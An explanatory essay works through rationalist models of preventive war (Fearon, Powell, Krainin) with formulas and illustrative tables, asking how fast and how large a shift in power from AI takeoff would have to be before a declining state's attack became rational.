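# When a fast shift in power makes preventive war rational, and what AI takeoff would mean for it

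## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A preventive war is one that a state starts to avoid bargaining or fighting later from a weaker position. The state that expects to lose power relative to its rival is the declining state, and the rival is the rising state. Levy (1987) pointed out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that even a country that is growing stronger may have a reason to attack a rival that is growing faster. Writers on war have worried about uneven growth since Thucydides, and AI raises a new version of that worry.

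Suppose a government learns that a rival is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. It expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks, to follow soon and make the rival much stronger. Is it rational to attack now? *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the most extreme version of this fear: other governments might think that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist its holder, and would use it to end their existence as independent states. Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that AI could give anyone such a lead, but a government that believed it could might attack even if that belief were wrong.

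Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the danger seriously enough to propose that states threaten sabotage to deter one another from bids for AI dominance. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's research when that research looks harmless, but they add that either might risk war if an extreme shift in power were clearly under way.

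### Why war is a puzzle

The government could make a deal instead of fighting now or later, so comparing only the two wars doesn't answer its question. The possibility of a deal also makes it surprisingly hard to explain why rational states fight at all.

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If both could foresee roughly how a war would end, they would do better to settle on those terms without fighting. Fearon (1995) therefore argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that any account of rational war must explain why the two sides failed to find a settlement both preferred, not just show that a state expected to gain more from war than it lost.

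Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models two states dividing a total worth 1 (territory, trade, influence). Let *p* be the rising state's chance of winning a war, and let *d* be the share of the total that the fighting destroys. The winner takes everything that survives, so the rising state expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war and the declining state expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

If *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, each side has an even chance of winning the 0.8 that survives a war, so each expects 0.4. An equal split without war gives each 0.5. Any split that leaves both sides with at least 0.4 is at least as good as war for both and better for at least one, so the rising state's share can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. This is the bargaining range. Its width is always *d*, the share that war would destroy. Changing *p* moves the range but doesn't change its width. At *p* = 0.8, the rising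 state expects 0.64 from war and the declining state 0.16, so the rising state's share can lie anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84. A weak state gets a small share within the range, but still at least as much as it would expect from fighting.

Who keeps the saving depends on the bargaining protocol, the rules on who makes offers. If the declining state can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer 0.4 and keep 0.6. If the rising state makes the offer instead, it will keep 0.6 and the declining state will get 0.4. The protocol matters a good deal once power starts to shift.

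The result assumes that both sides agree on *p*, that their leaders don't relish the gamble of war for its own sake, and that the stakes are divisible. Fearon doubted that stakes are often indivisible, since states can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Alaska, or trade concessions on other issues. Powell went further and argued that two states could award even an indivisible prize by lottery, with the same odds as a war but none of the destruction. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw might refuse to accept the result and fight anyway.

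That leaves two main explanations for war between rational states. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't and has reasons to bluff, so they may disagree about who would win. AI could make this worse because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count it the way intelligence services count planes or missiles. The second is the commitment problem, which matters most for a government watching a rival rise. Better intelligence would not remove it, because two states that agree exactly about their present and future strength can still end up at war.

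### How a coming shift breaks the deal

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side would break it once it became stronger. Patell and Guest define a commitment as a pledge about a future action, and a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the state will keep. No court can enforce a pledge between states, so adversaries have to judge it by what the state will want to do when the time comes.

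In an illustrative case, *d* stays at 0.2, while *p* rises from 0.5 this year to 0.9 next year and stays there. War today would give each side 0.4 a year from now on. Both would do better if the rising state promised the declining state 0.45 a year and kept 0.55. But from next year the rising state could expect 0.72 a year from fighting, so it would have no reason to go on accepting 0.55. The declining state would then get at most 0.28, and only 0.08 if the rising state dictated the terms. The declining state's government can foresee this, and even 0.28 is less than the 0.4 that war offers now.

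The rising state may be sincere when it makes the promise. It could also try to compensate the declining state in advance by handing over everything at stake this year. But one year's benefits may not make up for a loss that lasts decades. Whether they do depends on the size and speed of the shift and on how patient the declining state is.

According to Fearon, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger", and need not expect an attack. Nor does its distrust depend on doubts about the rival's character. In Fearon's model, each state knows exactly what the other wants and neither changes its mind, yet the rising state's promise is still worthless because that state will gain by breaking it. Evidence that a rival's present leaders mean well therefore doesn't settle whether the promise can be trusted.

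Fearon's historical example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could in principle have promised to hold back there, but the promise would have had little value because nobody could have enforced it once Russia was stronger. Fearon did not conclude that this problem alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and the preventive motive probably made them more willing to risk war.

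### Preventive war and preemptive attack

Political scientists distinguish between "preventive" and "preemptive" war, though the two words are close to synonyms in everyday speech. *Preventive War*, a later article by Levy, describes preemption as a response to an attack that seems imminent, meant to gain the advantage of striking first. Prevention is a response to an adverse shift in power, and the feared harm may be years away. Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian airfields was preemptive, and its 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive.

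Preemption does not require a shift in power. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other to leave him alone, even if both will shoot as well next year as they do today. Powell traces preemptive and preventive war to the same underlying inability to commit, but one would look for facts about the advantage of striking first to explain preemption, and about the future balance of power to explain prevention.

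Writing on AI often confuses preventive war with preemptive war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls an attack on a rival's project "preemptive" because it would have to come before superintelligence exists. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also uses "pre-emptive war" for an attack meant to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. On Levy's definitions, both attacks are preventive. But Levy also observed that the less time a declining state has to take other measures, the more its position resembles preemption. A very fast rise in AI would make a government's position more like preemption in this way.

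Levy also prefers the term "preventive *motive*" to "preventive war", because he could think of no actual war for which the motive was a sufficient cause. An incentive to attack is therefore not enough to predict that anyone will attack.

### How much the future counts

The declining state is weighing a war now against losses spread over many years, so it has to add up benefits that arrive at different dates. It does this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a benefit of 1 that arrives a year from now. At δ = 0.96, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.96 today if it arrives in one year, about 0.66 if it arrives in ten years, and about 0.44 if it arrives in twenty.

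With a discount factor of δ, a benefit of 1 a year forever, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.96 that is 25, of which 24 comes from future years. For a patient state, most of the value at stake therefore lies in the period after its rival has risen, so a one-off payment may do little to reassure it. At δ = 0.5 the benefit is worth only 2, and half of that comes from the present year.

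*d* is the share of all present and future benefits that a war destroys. At δ = 0.96 those benefits add up to 25 years' worth, so a war with *d* = 0.2 is very destructive, wiping out five full years of everything the two states have to divide. Fearon instead measures the loss from war as a fixed amount for each state, so one has to convert between the two measures before comparing results.

No obvious source reports a government's δ. Levy suggests that elected leaders may have short horizons, because they suffer the political damage from a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. That would lower δ and weaken the preventive motive. He also cites evidence that people discount future losses less than future gains, which would raise δ and strengthen the motive when a state expects to decline.

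### From AI capability to national power

An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Rendall and colleagues contrast a slow arrival of superintelligence, which would give states and societies time to adapt, with an "intelligence explosion". In an intelligence explosion, AI systems help build better ones, which are then even better at building the next.

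None of this is yet a shift in power. The models of war include *p*, the chance of winning, but no measure of how clever a country's AI is. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything in practice. RAND (2026), the American policy research organisation, similarly treats developing AGI, turning AI into military power and adopting it across the economy as three separate races. A state could lead in developing AGI but lag in turning AI into military power.

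The length of the power shift, *T*, is the number of years over which *p* rises, and it needs a separate estimate from the length of the takeoff. A one-year takeoff might lead to a ten-year shift if new weapons take that long to build. Or capability might grow steadily for years with little military effect, then cross a threshold, such as the ability to find an enemy's missile submarines, that moves *p* a long way at once. Levy argues that limited shifts are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross such a threshold, and gives the acquisition of nuclear weapons as the clearest case. Whether AI could have an effect on that scale is contested, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all.

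| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration above |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | The rising state's chance of winning if war began at a given date | 0.5, rising to 0.9 |
| *d* | The share of all present and future benefits that war destroys | 0.2 |
| δ | The value today of a benefit of 1 a year away | 0.96 |
| *T* | The number of years the shift takes | 1 |

The size of the shift is the total rise in *p*, here 0.4. Its speed is how much of that rise happens in a year, or in one round of bargaining.

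### What the judgment needs

The government in the opening example needs to estimate both the size and the speed of the shift in power. Most of the debate over AI has been about speed, but Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow shifts can also cause preventive war if they persist for long enough.

It also needs to know what losses an attack would bring and what it would achieve. Levy notes that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the benefit of a strike may be too temporary to justify the risk. An attack that delays a rival's AI by six months may be worth less than it looks, even if the losses are small. A war between nuclear powers could have a *d* far above 0.2.

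Finally, the shift may not have to happen as feared, because the rising state might be able to slow its rise or limit what it could later do with its strength. That helps only if the declining state can see that it has done so.

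## Testing a sudden shift: the condition for war in Fearon's and Powell's models

To find out whether a coming shift gives it a reason to attack, a government can compare what it would get by fighting now with the most it could get by waiting. If fighting is worth more, no deal that the rising state would keep can prevent the war. Fearon made this comparison in his 1995 model, and Powell restated it in 2006 with *d* as the cost of war.

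### From two payoffs to one test

The two states divide benefits worth 1 in every period, which for now can be a year. The rising state would win a war this year with probability *p*. Next year its chance jumps to *p*′ and stays there. Each year the declining state proposes a division, which the rising state can accept or reject by fighting. The declining state can also attack. There can be only one war, and its result is permanent.

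If the declining state fights now, it expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) a year. Multiplied by 1/(1 − δ), the value of 1 a year forever, that comes to:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / (1 − δ)

If it waits, it can get at most everything this year, which is 1. From next year on, it has to leave the rising state at least *p*′(1 − *d*) a year, since that state could expect as much from a war. The declining state can therefore keep at most 1 − *p*′(1 − *d*) a year, starting a year from now. The best possible outcome of waiting is worth:

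1 + δ[1 − *p*′(1 − *d*)] / (1 − δ)

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − δ*p*′(1 − *d*)

Collecting the terms that contain a chance of winning on the left leaves only *d* on the right:

δ*p*′(1 − *d*) − *p*(1 − *d*) > *d*

Dividing by 1 − *d* gives the test:

**δ*p*′ − *p* > *d*/(1 − *d*)**

Suppose *p* = 0.5, *d* = 0.2 and δ = 0.96. The right side is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so δ*p*′ must exceed 0.75, which means *p*′ must exceed about 0.78. The rival's chance of winning would have to rise by about 28 percentage points in a single year. Powell suspected that ordinary differences in economic growth shift power too slowly to meet this condition.

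The earlier illustration, a jump from 0.5 to 0.9, easily meets the condition for war. Compared with fighting, waiting would gain the declining state at most 0.6 this year and lose it at least 0.12 in every later year. At δ = 0.96, those later losses have a present value of at least 2.88.

War would still be wasteful, because each state would expect only 10 from fighting, out of a total of 25. The best peace the declining state could hope for would give it 7.72 and the rising state 17.28. The rising state would give up another 2.28 to avoid a war that would leave it 7.28 worse off. But it has already handed over everything it has this year, and nobody would believe a promise of more in later years. If it could hand over a little more than three years' worth of benefits at once, the states could avoid war.

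### Why patience makes an attack more attractive

In this model, impatient governments are the ones that wait rather than attack, because the benefits of waiting come before the losses.

At δ = 0.5, fighting is worth 0.8 to the declining state in the illustration, because the whole future counts for only one year's benefits. Waiting brings it up to 1 this year alone, so waiting would be better even if the rival were certain to win any war from next year on. At *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the left side of the test can never rise above zero, so no jump justifies an attack, however small *d* is. With *d* = 0.2, δ has to be above 0.75 before any jump is large enough.

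The table gives illustrative thresholds that *p*′ must exceed within one period if the rival starts with an even chance of winning.

| Cost of war (*d*) | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.96 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.69 | No jump is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | No jump is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | No jump is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.97 | No jump is enough | No jump is enough |

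As δ approaches 1, the year of waiting stops mattering and the test becomes whether the shift is larger than *d*/(1 − *d*). For very patient states, a war that destroys a fifth of everything requires a shift of more than 0.25, and further patience doesn't lower that threshold.

### Fearon's original version

Fearon's own game differs from Powell's restatement in two ways. The rising state makes the demands, and each state loses a fixed amount by fighting. Schub, in *Unfair Fights*, gives the resulting condition, which in the present notation is:

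δ*p*′ − *p* > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *c* is the war's cost to the declining state. The left side is the same as before, but the threshold on the right is far lower. In the running illustration, the declining state's share of the destruction equals 2.5 years' worth of benefits. With *c* = 2.5 and δ = 0.96, the right side is only 0.004, so a rise from 0.5 to just over 0.525 satisfies the condition.

This is because, in Fearon's model, the stronger rising state would demand so much next year that its rival would be only just willing to accept. The declining state would end up as badly off as if it had fought next year and borne the cost of war then. Waiting only postpones that cost by a year, so the cost does very little to discourage an attack today. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps what is saved by avoiding war, so it has much more to lose by fighting. The gap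 between 0.525 and 0.78 comes from this difference in who makes the offers.

Schub also looks at the starting balance of power. *p* doesn't appear on the right side of Fearon's condition, so the shift needed for war is the same whether the rising state starts out weak or strong. Schub argues that this is unrealistic, because fighting a weak country costs less than fighting a strong one. Once the cost of war depends on the rival's strength, a weaker rival needs a smaller rise to provoke an attack. In Powell's version, suppose a rival has a 10% chance of winning and a war with it would destroy 5% of the benefits. It would provoke an attack if its chance of winning rose to 16%, a gain of six points, compared with 28 points for the equal rival above.

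Risk-averse leaders have a further reason to avoid war because its outcome is uncertain, and the outcome is most uncertain when the two sides are equally powerful. Schub finds that the shift in power needed to make preventive war rational therefore grows as the rival approaches equality and shrinks beyond that point. On this reasoning, Schub is fairly optimistic about the United States and China, and more worried about weak states that seek weapons of mass destruction.

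### The general condition

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, had already shown that the one-step test is a special case of a broader argument. That argument applies to any two parties that divide a stream of benefits, cannot commit to future divisions, and can each use some kind of power to secure a share while destroying part of the stream. It depends on each party's minmax payoff, which is the amount that party can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the war model, this is what a state expects from fighting.

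Let *B* be the value of the whole stream, and let *M*ᴿ and *M*ᴰ be what the rising and declining states can each secure by force. Bargaining breaks down if:

δ*M*ᴿ(next period) − *M*ᴿ(now) > *B* − [*M*ᴿ(now) + *M*ᴰ(now)]

In these models, peace cannot hold if what the rising state can secure increases from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the total after each side receives what it could secure by force today.

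Powell gives three readings of the condition, which are all the same inequality with the terms rearranged. The numbers below are for the illustrative jump from 0.5 to 0.9, where *B* = 25, each side can secure 10 today, and the rising state can secure 18 next year (worth 17.28 now).

| Reading | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| The shift in what the rising state can secure is larger than the bargaining surplus | 7.28 | 5 |
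| What the declining state can secure now, plus what the rising state can secure next year, is more than there is to divide | 27.28 | 25 |
| What the declining state can secure now is more than the rising state can hand over this year and credibly promise for later | 10 | 7.72 |

The last reading is the most useful to a government trying to avoid war. The rising state could prevent the war if it could transfer more immediately or credibly promise to transfer more in later years.

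The general condition also covers shifts that may not happen, because Powell uses the expected value of what a party could secure next period. Suppose the rival's chance of winning will either jump to 0.9 next year or stay at 0.5 for good. With the same *d* and δ, the rival's expected chance of winning has to exceed 0.78 to justify an attack. A certain jump to 0.9 would meet that condition, but if the jump is uncertain, the declining state would need to be about 70% sure of it.

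Powell found the same mechanism in several models that are not about war between states. In one, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite stages a coup during an economic slump because the poor majority cannot commit to keeping taxes low after it ends. In Fearon's model of civil war, rebels fight while the government is weak because they expect it to recover and take back whatever it has conceded. In Rui de Figueiredo's model of party politics, a party that seldom holds office protects its policies with procedures that its opponents will find hard to undo, even though these make the policies work less well.

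This breadth is reassuring about the logic, but it isn't evidence that the mechanism causes wars. Powell thought the direct evidence was strongest for legislatures, where a party that loses an election can lose most of its power overnight. Powell was less sure how power could shift so quickly in other settings, and the models assume the shift without explaining its cause.

### Why an unchanging rivalry escapes the condition

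Patience has the opposite effect here from its best-known effect in game theory. In a repeated game, where the same players face the same choices over and over, patient players can sustain cooperation because each fears losing the other's future cooperation. The folk theorem, a standard result, guarantees that such games have efficient outcomes if the players are patient enough.

Powell's condition can never hold in a game of that kind. If nothing changes, each player can secure the same amount next period as today, so discounting makes the left side negative (or zero, if the player can secure nothing). The right side cannot be negative, because the total must be large enough to give both players what they can secure. In the running illustration, with *p* fixed at 0.5, the left side is −0.4 and the right side is 5.

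A coming shift in power removes the basis for cooperation. As the rising state grows stronger, it can secure more for itself however its rival responds, so it has less to fear from breaking a promise. De Figueiredo's party is in the rival's position. It cannot deter its opponents from overturning its policies, because it will rarely be in office to retaliate.

The two kinds of model also differ in how firmly they predict conflict. Repeated games can have wasteful outcomes, but they also have better ones, and Powell considers a conflict weakly explained if the players could have reached a better outcome instead. When the inefficiency condition holds along every efficient path, meaning every course of events that wastes nothing, the players cannot sustain any efficient outcome. In the war model, this means that no combination of threats and promises would keep the peace.

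### When each side bears its own costs

A single *d* cannot represent a war that hurts one side much more than the other. The 2004 article therefore includes a version with separate costs. Let *c*ᴰ and *c*ᴿ be the yearly costs of war to the declining and rising states, each as a share of the yearly benefits, and let Δ be the size of the jump, *p*′ − *p*. Powell's condition is then:

δΔ > (1 − δ)*p* + *c*ᴰ + δ*c*ᴿ

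If each side's cost is 0.1, with *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.96 as before, the jump has to exceed about 0.23. This is less than the 0.28 in the version with a single *d*, where the rising state's expected loss from fighting grows with its chance of winning.

Now suppose the attack costs the declining state only 0.02 and costs its target, the rising state, 0.18. The required shift hardly changes, at about 0.22, because only the sum of the two costs matters for very patient states. A target that would suffer badly in a war next year will concede more next year to avoid one, which raises the value of waiting. This holds only if the declining state can extract those concessions. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes the demands, so its costs don't enter the condition, and a declining state with low costs needs a smaller shift to justify attacking.

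### How destructive a war can be before no shift justifies it

Since *p*′ cannot exceed 1, the one-step test sets a limit on how costly a preventive war can be. The most extreme shift possible is one after which the rising state is certain to win. For a perfectly patient declining state, the test then becomes 1 − *p* > *d*/(1 − *d*), which rearranges to:

*d* < (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.5 the limit is one third. If this test captures the only reason for war, no shift in power, however large, justifies a war that would destroy a third or more of all benefits. At δ = 0.96 the limit falls to about 0.32. The limit rises with the declining state's present chance of winning. A state with a 20% chance could rationally accept a war that destroyed up to 17% of all benefits, and one with an 80% chance could accept up to 44%. Even for a state certain to win today, the war would have to destroy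 less than half.

The limit exists because war would destroy part of what the states are fighting over, even if the rising state were sure to win. With *d* at one third, a rising state sure of victory would get two thirds from a war, so the declining state could offer it two thirds and keep one third. Fighting today would give the declining state an even chance at the surviving two thirds, which is also worth one third.

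If two assumptions hold, this result nearly rules out preventive war between nuclear powers. A government should check both before relying on it. One is that a helpless state could still hold out for everything its rival saves by not fighting. If the rising state dictated the terms, it could leave the helpless state less.

The other assumption is that a war next year would be as destructive as a war today. A state with far superior weapons might win with few losses, and would then have little reason to offer its rival anything. In the most extreme case, the rising state is certain to win next year and loses nothing by fighting. With δ = 0.96 and *p* = 0.5, the limit on the cost of a war today then rises from about 0.32 to 0.92. So if the rising state could later win with few losses, even a very destructive war can look rational to its rival now.

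### Why failing the test does not guarantee peace

The test is a sufficient condition for war. It compares what the declining state would get by fighting with the most it could get by waiting. If fighting is better, the shift leads to war in the model, whichever state makes the offers. A shift that fails the test may also lead to war, because the declining state may get less than that maximum by waiting.

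The test assumes that the rising state hands over everything in the first year, but in the version with a territorial status quo, the declining state keeps the territory it already holds until the rising state becomes strong enough to demand more. If the declining state holds half, the threshold in the running example falls from 0.78 to about 0.76. Powell notes that this gap disappears as states become more patient. Giving the rising state the power to make demands, as in Fearon's original game, lowers the threshold much more.

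A shift may also continue for several periods. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) gives a condition that predicts war in a wider range of cases than earlier models did, including shifts that lead to war only after a delay.

Other causes of war can operate at the same time. In the 2006 article, Powell applies the general condition to one of them, the advantage of striking first. Suppose a state's chance of winning is higher by *f* if it attacks and lower by *f* if its rival does. A state that chooses to talk lets its rival strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of 2*f*. Patient states will fight if 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. With *d* = 0.2, they will fight if *f* is more than 0.125, even if neither state is growing stronger.

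Powell also describes a route to war that needs no shift in power. If two states must spend heavily on arms forever to deter each other, one of them may prefer to fight once and save the money. For very patient states, this can happen whenever *d* is smaller than the combined share of resources that the two spend on arms. As an example, Powell cites a 1953 letter by President Eisenhower, who thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might oblige the United States to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment.

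Finally, the test treats each state as a single decision-maker, but a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would strengthen its hold on office.

### What counts as a period

The hardest problem in applying the test is deciding how long a period lasts. A period is the time between one round of bargaining and the next, and it has no fixed length in the models. The length chosen affects the discount factor, how much the rising state can hand over before it grows stronger, and, most importantly, how much of the shift happens in one period.

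Suppose the rival's chance of winning will rise steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over twelve months, with *d* = 0.2 and a yearly δ of 0.96. If a period is a year, the left side of the test is 0.36, above the required 0.25, so war follows. If a period is a month, the same shift is split into twelve steps of about 0.03 each, and the monthly discount factor is about 0.997. The left side is then about 0.03 every month, so the test fails each time.

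Government practice doesn't settle how long a period in the model should be. Diplomats can exchange new offers within days, armed forces may need months to prepare an attack, and budgets usually run for a year. The model gives no reason to prefer one of these periods, which is a serious problem for applying the test to AI. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's commitment problem to argue that the approach of superintelligence brings a significant risk of war, but a one-year takeoff could count as one large step or as fifty-two small weekly ones. The shorter the period, the smaller each step of a steady rise becomes, while the required size stays at *d*/(1 − *d*) or more. A government that applied the test daily would never find a steady shift large enough to justify war, even if its rival was going to be invincible by the end of the year.

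## Testing a shift that takes years: Krainin's condition

Powell's test fails on the twelve-month rise because it covers only the next round. In January, it measures what the rival could gain from a war in February. But a rival that expects its chance of winning a war to reach 90% by December has no reason to settle for February's terms, because it can wait and demand much more in December. Krainin modelled shifts that last any number of periods, and the resulting condition for war accounts for the rival's option to wait.

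### Looking ahead to the peak

In the same setting as before, *p* is the rising state's chance of winning a war today, and *p*(*t*) is its chance *t* years from now.

The rising state always has a simple plan available. It can keep the peace until year *t*, accept nothing at all in the meantime if it has to, and then fight. Today that plan is worth:

δᵗ*p*(*t*)(1 − *d*) / (1 − δ)

This is the rival's discounted war value. It rises as the rival gets stronger and falls as the war moves further into the future, so it peaks at some date. If *p* climbs quickly until the shift ends in year *T*, the peak comes in that year.

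As long as peace lasts, the rising state must get at least this peak value, since otherwise it would do better to wait and fight. The declining state can get at most what remains of the total, 1/(1 − δ). It does better by fighting today if:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − δᵀ*p*(*T*)(1 − *d*)

Rearranging this in the same way as the one-step test gives:

**δᵀ*p*(*T*) − *p* > *d*/(1 − *d*)**

With *T* = 1, this is Powell's test. With a longer *T*, the whole shift counts towards the threshold, but the final win probability is discounted for every year the shift takes.

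*T* is measured in calendar years and δ is a yearly discount factor, so the number of bargaining rounds in a year no longer matters. If the states bargain monthly, the discount factor for each round is δ to the power 1/12, and twelve of these multiply to δ. For the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in twelve months, the left side of the condition is 0.96 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.364 whether the states bargain yearly, monthly or daily. This exceeds the threshold of 0.25, so peace cannot last through the year.

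### A case that the one-step test misses

Suppose *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.95 in two equal yearly steps, passing through 0.725, with *d* = 0.2 and δ = 0.96. The left side of Powell's test is 0.196 in the first year and 0.187 in the second, both below 0.25. The left side of Krainin's condition is 0.9216 × 0.95 − 0.5, or about 0.376, well above 0.25.

A war today would give the declining state the equivalent of 10 years of benefits. If it waits, it can have all the benefits for two years, worth 1.96, and then at most 0.24 of them each year, worth 5.53 today. The total from waiting is at most 7.49, which is less than it would get from war.

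The one-step test assumes that next year the rising state will get 14.5, its payoff from a war that year. If so, the declining state could hope for about 11.1 by waiting, more than the 10 it would get from fighting. But next year the rising state will be only a year away from a war worth 19 to it, so it will hold out for at least 18.24.

In this example, the declining state will either attack immediately or never attack. It could keep its rival down to 14.5 only by attacking next year, but by then an attack would be worth 5.5 to it, while accepting its decline would be worth 6.76.

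### Finding the right *T*

*T* should be the year in which the discounted war value peaks, which can come well before the shift ends. Suppose *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in three years and then to 0.95 over another ten. At *T* = 3 the left side is 0.296, and war follows. At *T* = 13 it is only 0.06, so someone who tested only the end of the shift would wrongly conclude that there was no danger.

The discounted war value grows only in years when *p* rises by a factor of more than 1/δ, which is about 1.04 at δ = 0.96. For a rival with an even chance of winning, that means a rise of just over two percentage points a year. If *p* never grows that fast, the discounted war value is highest today and the condition cannot hold, no matter how long the rise continues or how small the losses from war.

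### How slow a dangerous shift can be

Suppose a rival starts with a one-in-three chance of winning, again with δ = 0.96 and *d* = 0.2. The illustrative table shows the factor by which *p* must grow each year for war to follow, and the resulting final win probability and average yearly rise.

| Length of the shift (*T*, years) | Required yearly growth factor | Final win probability | Average rise per year (percentage points) |
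|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.61 | 27 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 0.63 | 15 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 9 |
| 6 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 8 | 1.12 | 0.81 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 5 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 5 |

The discounted win probability has to rise from 0.33 to 0.58, a gain of 75%, however long the shift takes. Over twelve years, just under 5% a year is enough. But *p* also has to grow by about 4% a year to offset discounting, so the required yearly factor can never fall below 1.04.

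A slow shift can therefore cause war with a much smaller change each year, but the total change has to be considerably larger. The rival whose rise takes twelve years has to go from being the likely loser to being almost certain to win. At fourteen years the formula requires a win probability above 1, so no shift that long would cause war in this example.

A similar limit applies to any starting point. The next table gives illustrative figures for the longest shift, in whole years, that meets the condition when the rival starts with an even chance of winning and ends up practically certain to win.

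| Cost of war (*d*) | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.96 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 1 | None |

A government's patience, δ, matters far more for a slow shift than for a sudden one. In the running example, raising δ from 0.96 to 0.99 lowers the one-year threshold only from 0.78 to 0.76, but it raises the length of the longest dangerous shift from seven years to 28. Nobody can observe a government's δ, so any judgment about a shift that takes a decade or more is much less certain than one about a shift that takes a year.

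### Why a decade is not one long period

Running the one-step test on a ten-year shift as if it were a single jump requires a ten-year discount factor, which is about 0.66 when the one-year factor is 0.96. For a steady rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the left side is then 0.96^10 × 0.9 − 0.5 ≈ 0.098, far below the threshold of 0.25. Using the one-year factor by mistake would give 0.96 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.364 again and appear to imply war.

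Using the ten-year discount factor fixes the arithmetic, but a ten-year period still implies that nobody can attack or demand new terms until the decade is up. This is an odd assumption, because states that could hold each other to terms for ten years would already have much of the commitment power they are supposed to lack in the model. Krainin's condition doesn't need it, because it lets the states bargain or fight in every year of the shift, so a war can also start partway through.

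### Why war may come late

When the condition holds, peace cannot last until the peak, but Krainin found that the declining state may wait before it attacks.

A declining state that knows war is coming still has to choose when to start it. Each year it waits preserves the benefits that fighting would have destroyed that year, but also lets the rival grow stronger.

At *p* = 0.5, attacking today is worth 10 to the declining state. If it waits a year and then attacks, it gets at most 1 this year plus the discounted value of next year's war. That total is 10.02 if *p* rises to 0.53, so waiting is slightly better, but only 9.83 if *p* rises to 0.54, so the state attacks now. The threshold is a rise of about three points in the coming year.

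A path that starts slowly and then accelerates is therefore dangerous in a way that is easy to overlook. In the illustration below, *p* rises by a point a year for four years and then to 0.95 over the next two.

| Year | *p* | Rise over the coming year (points) | Left side of Krainin's condition (threshold 0.25) | What the declining state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.24 | Waits |
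| 1 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.26 | Waits |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.29 | Waits |
| 3 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.31 | Waits |
| 4 | 0.54 | 21 | 0.34 | Attacks |
| 5 | 0.75 | 20 | 0.16 | Accepts its decline, if it has not attacked already |

A government that applied the condition only in year 0 would find no reason for war. It also has to check every future date, because if the condition holds in any later year, peace will break down at some point. In this example, waiting until year 4 is worth about 0.75 more to the declining state than attacking at once, because the states avoid four years of destruction.

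If AI adds little to military power for several years and then a great deal, the danger in the model is greatest just before the rapid increase. Calm relations during the early years wouldn't be evidence that the later increase was safe, since a state that intended to fight later would be just as calm.

The declining state also has to foresee the surge. If its analysts recognise the acceleration only in year 5, attacking is worth 5 to it and accepting its decline is worth 6.76. On these assumptions, a takeoff that surprised the rival would be less likely to cause a preventive war than one everybody had forecast.

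### When the rising state makes the demands

So far the declining state has made the offers and kept whatever the two sides save by not fighting. Now suppose the rising state has that power instead. Every year it offers the declining state just enough to prevent an attack. The declining state never gets more than it would from fighting, so it only has to compare a war this year with a war next year. War follows if the rise in *p* over the coming year is greater than:

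**((1 − δ)/δ) × (*p* + *d*/(1 − *d*))**

At *p* = 0.5, *d* = 0.2 and δ = 0.96, this comes to about 0.031, the same three-point threshold that determined when the declining state would attack in the accelerating example. Here the threshold determines whether there is a war at all, rather than only the timing of a war that was coming anyway.

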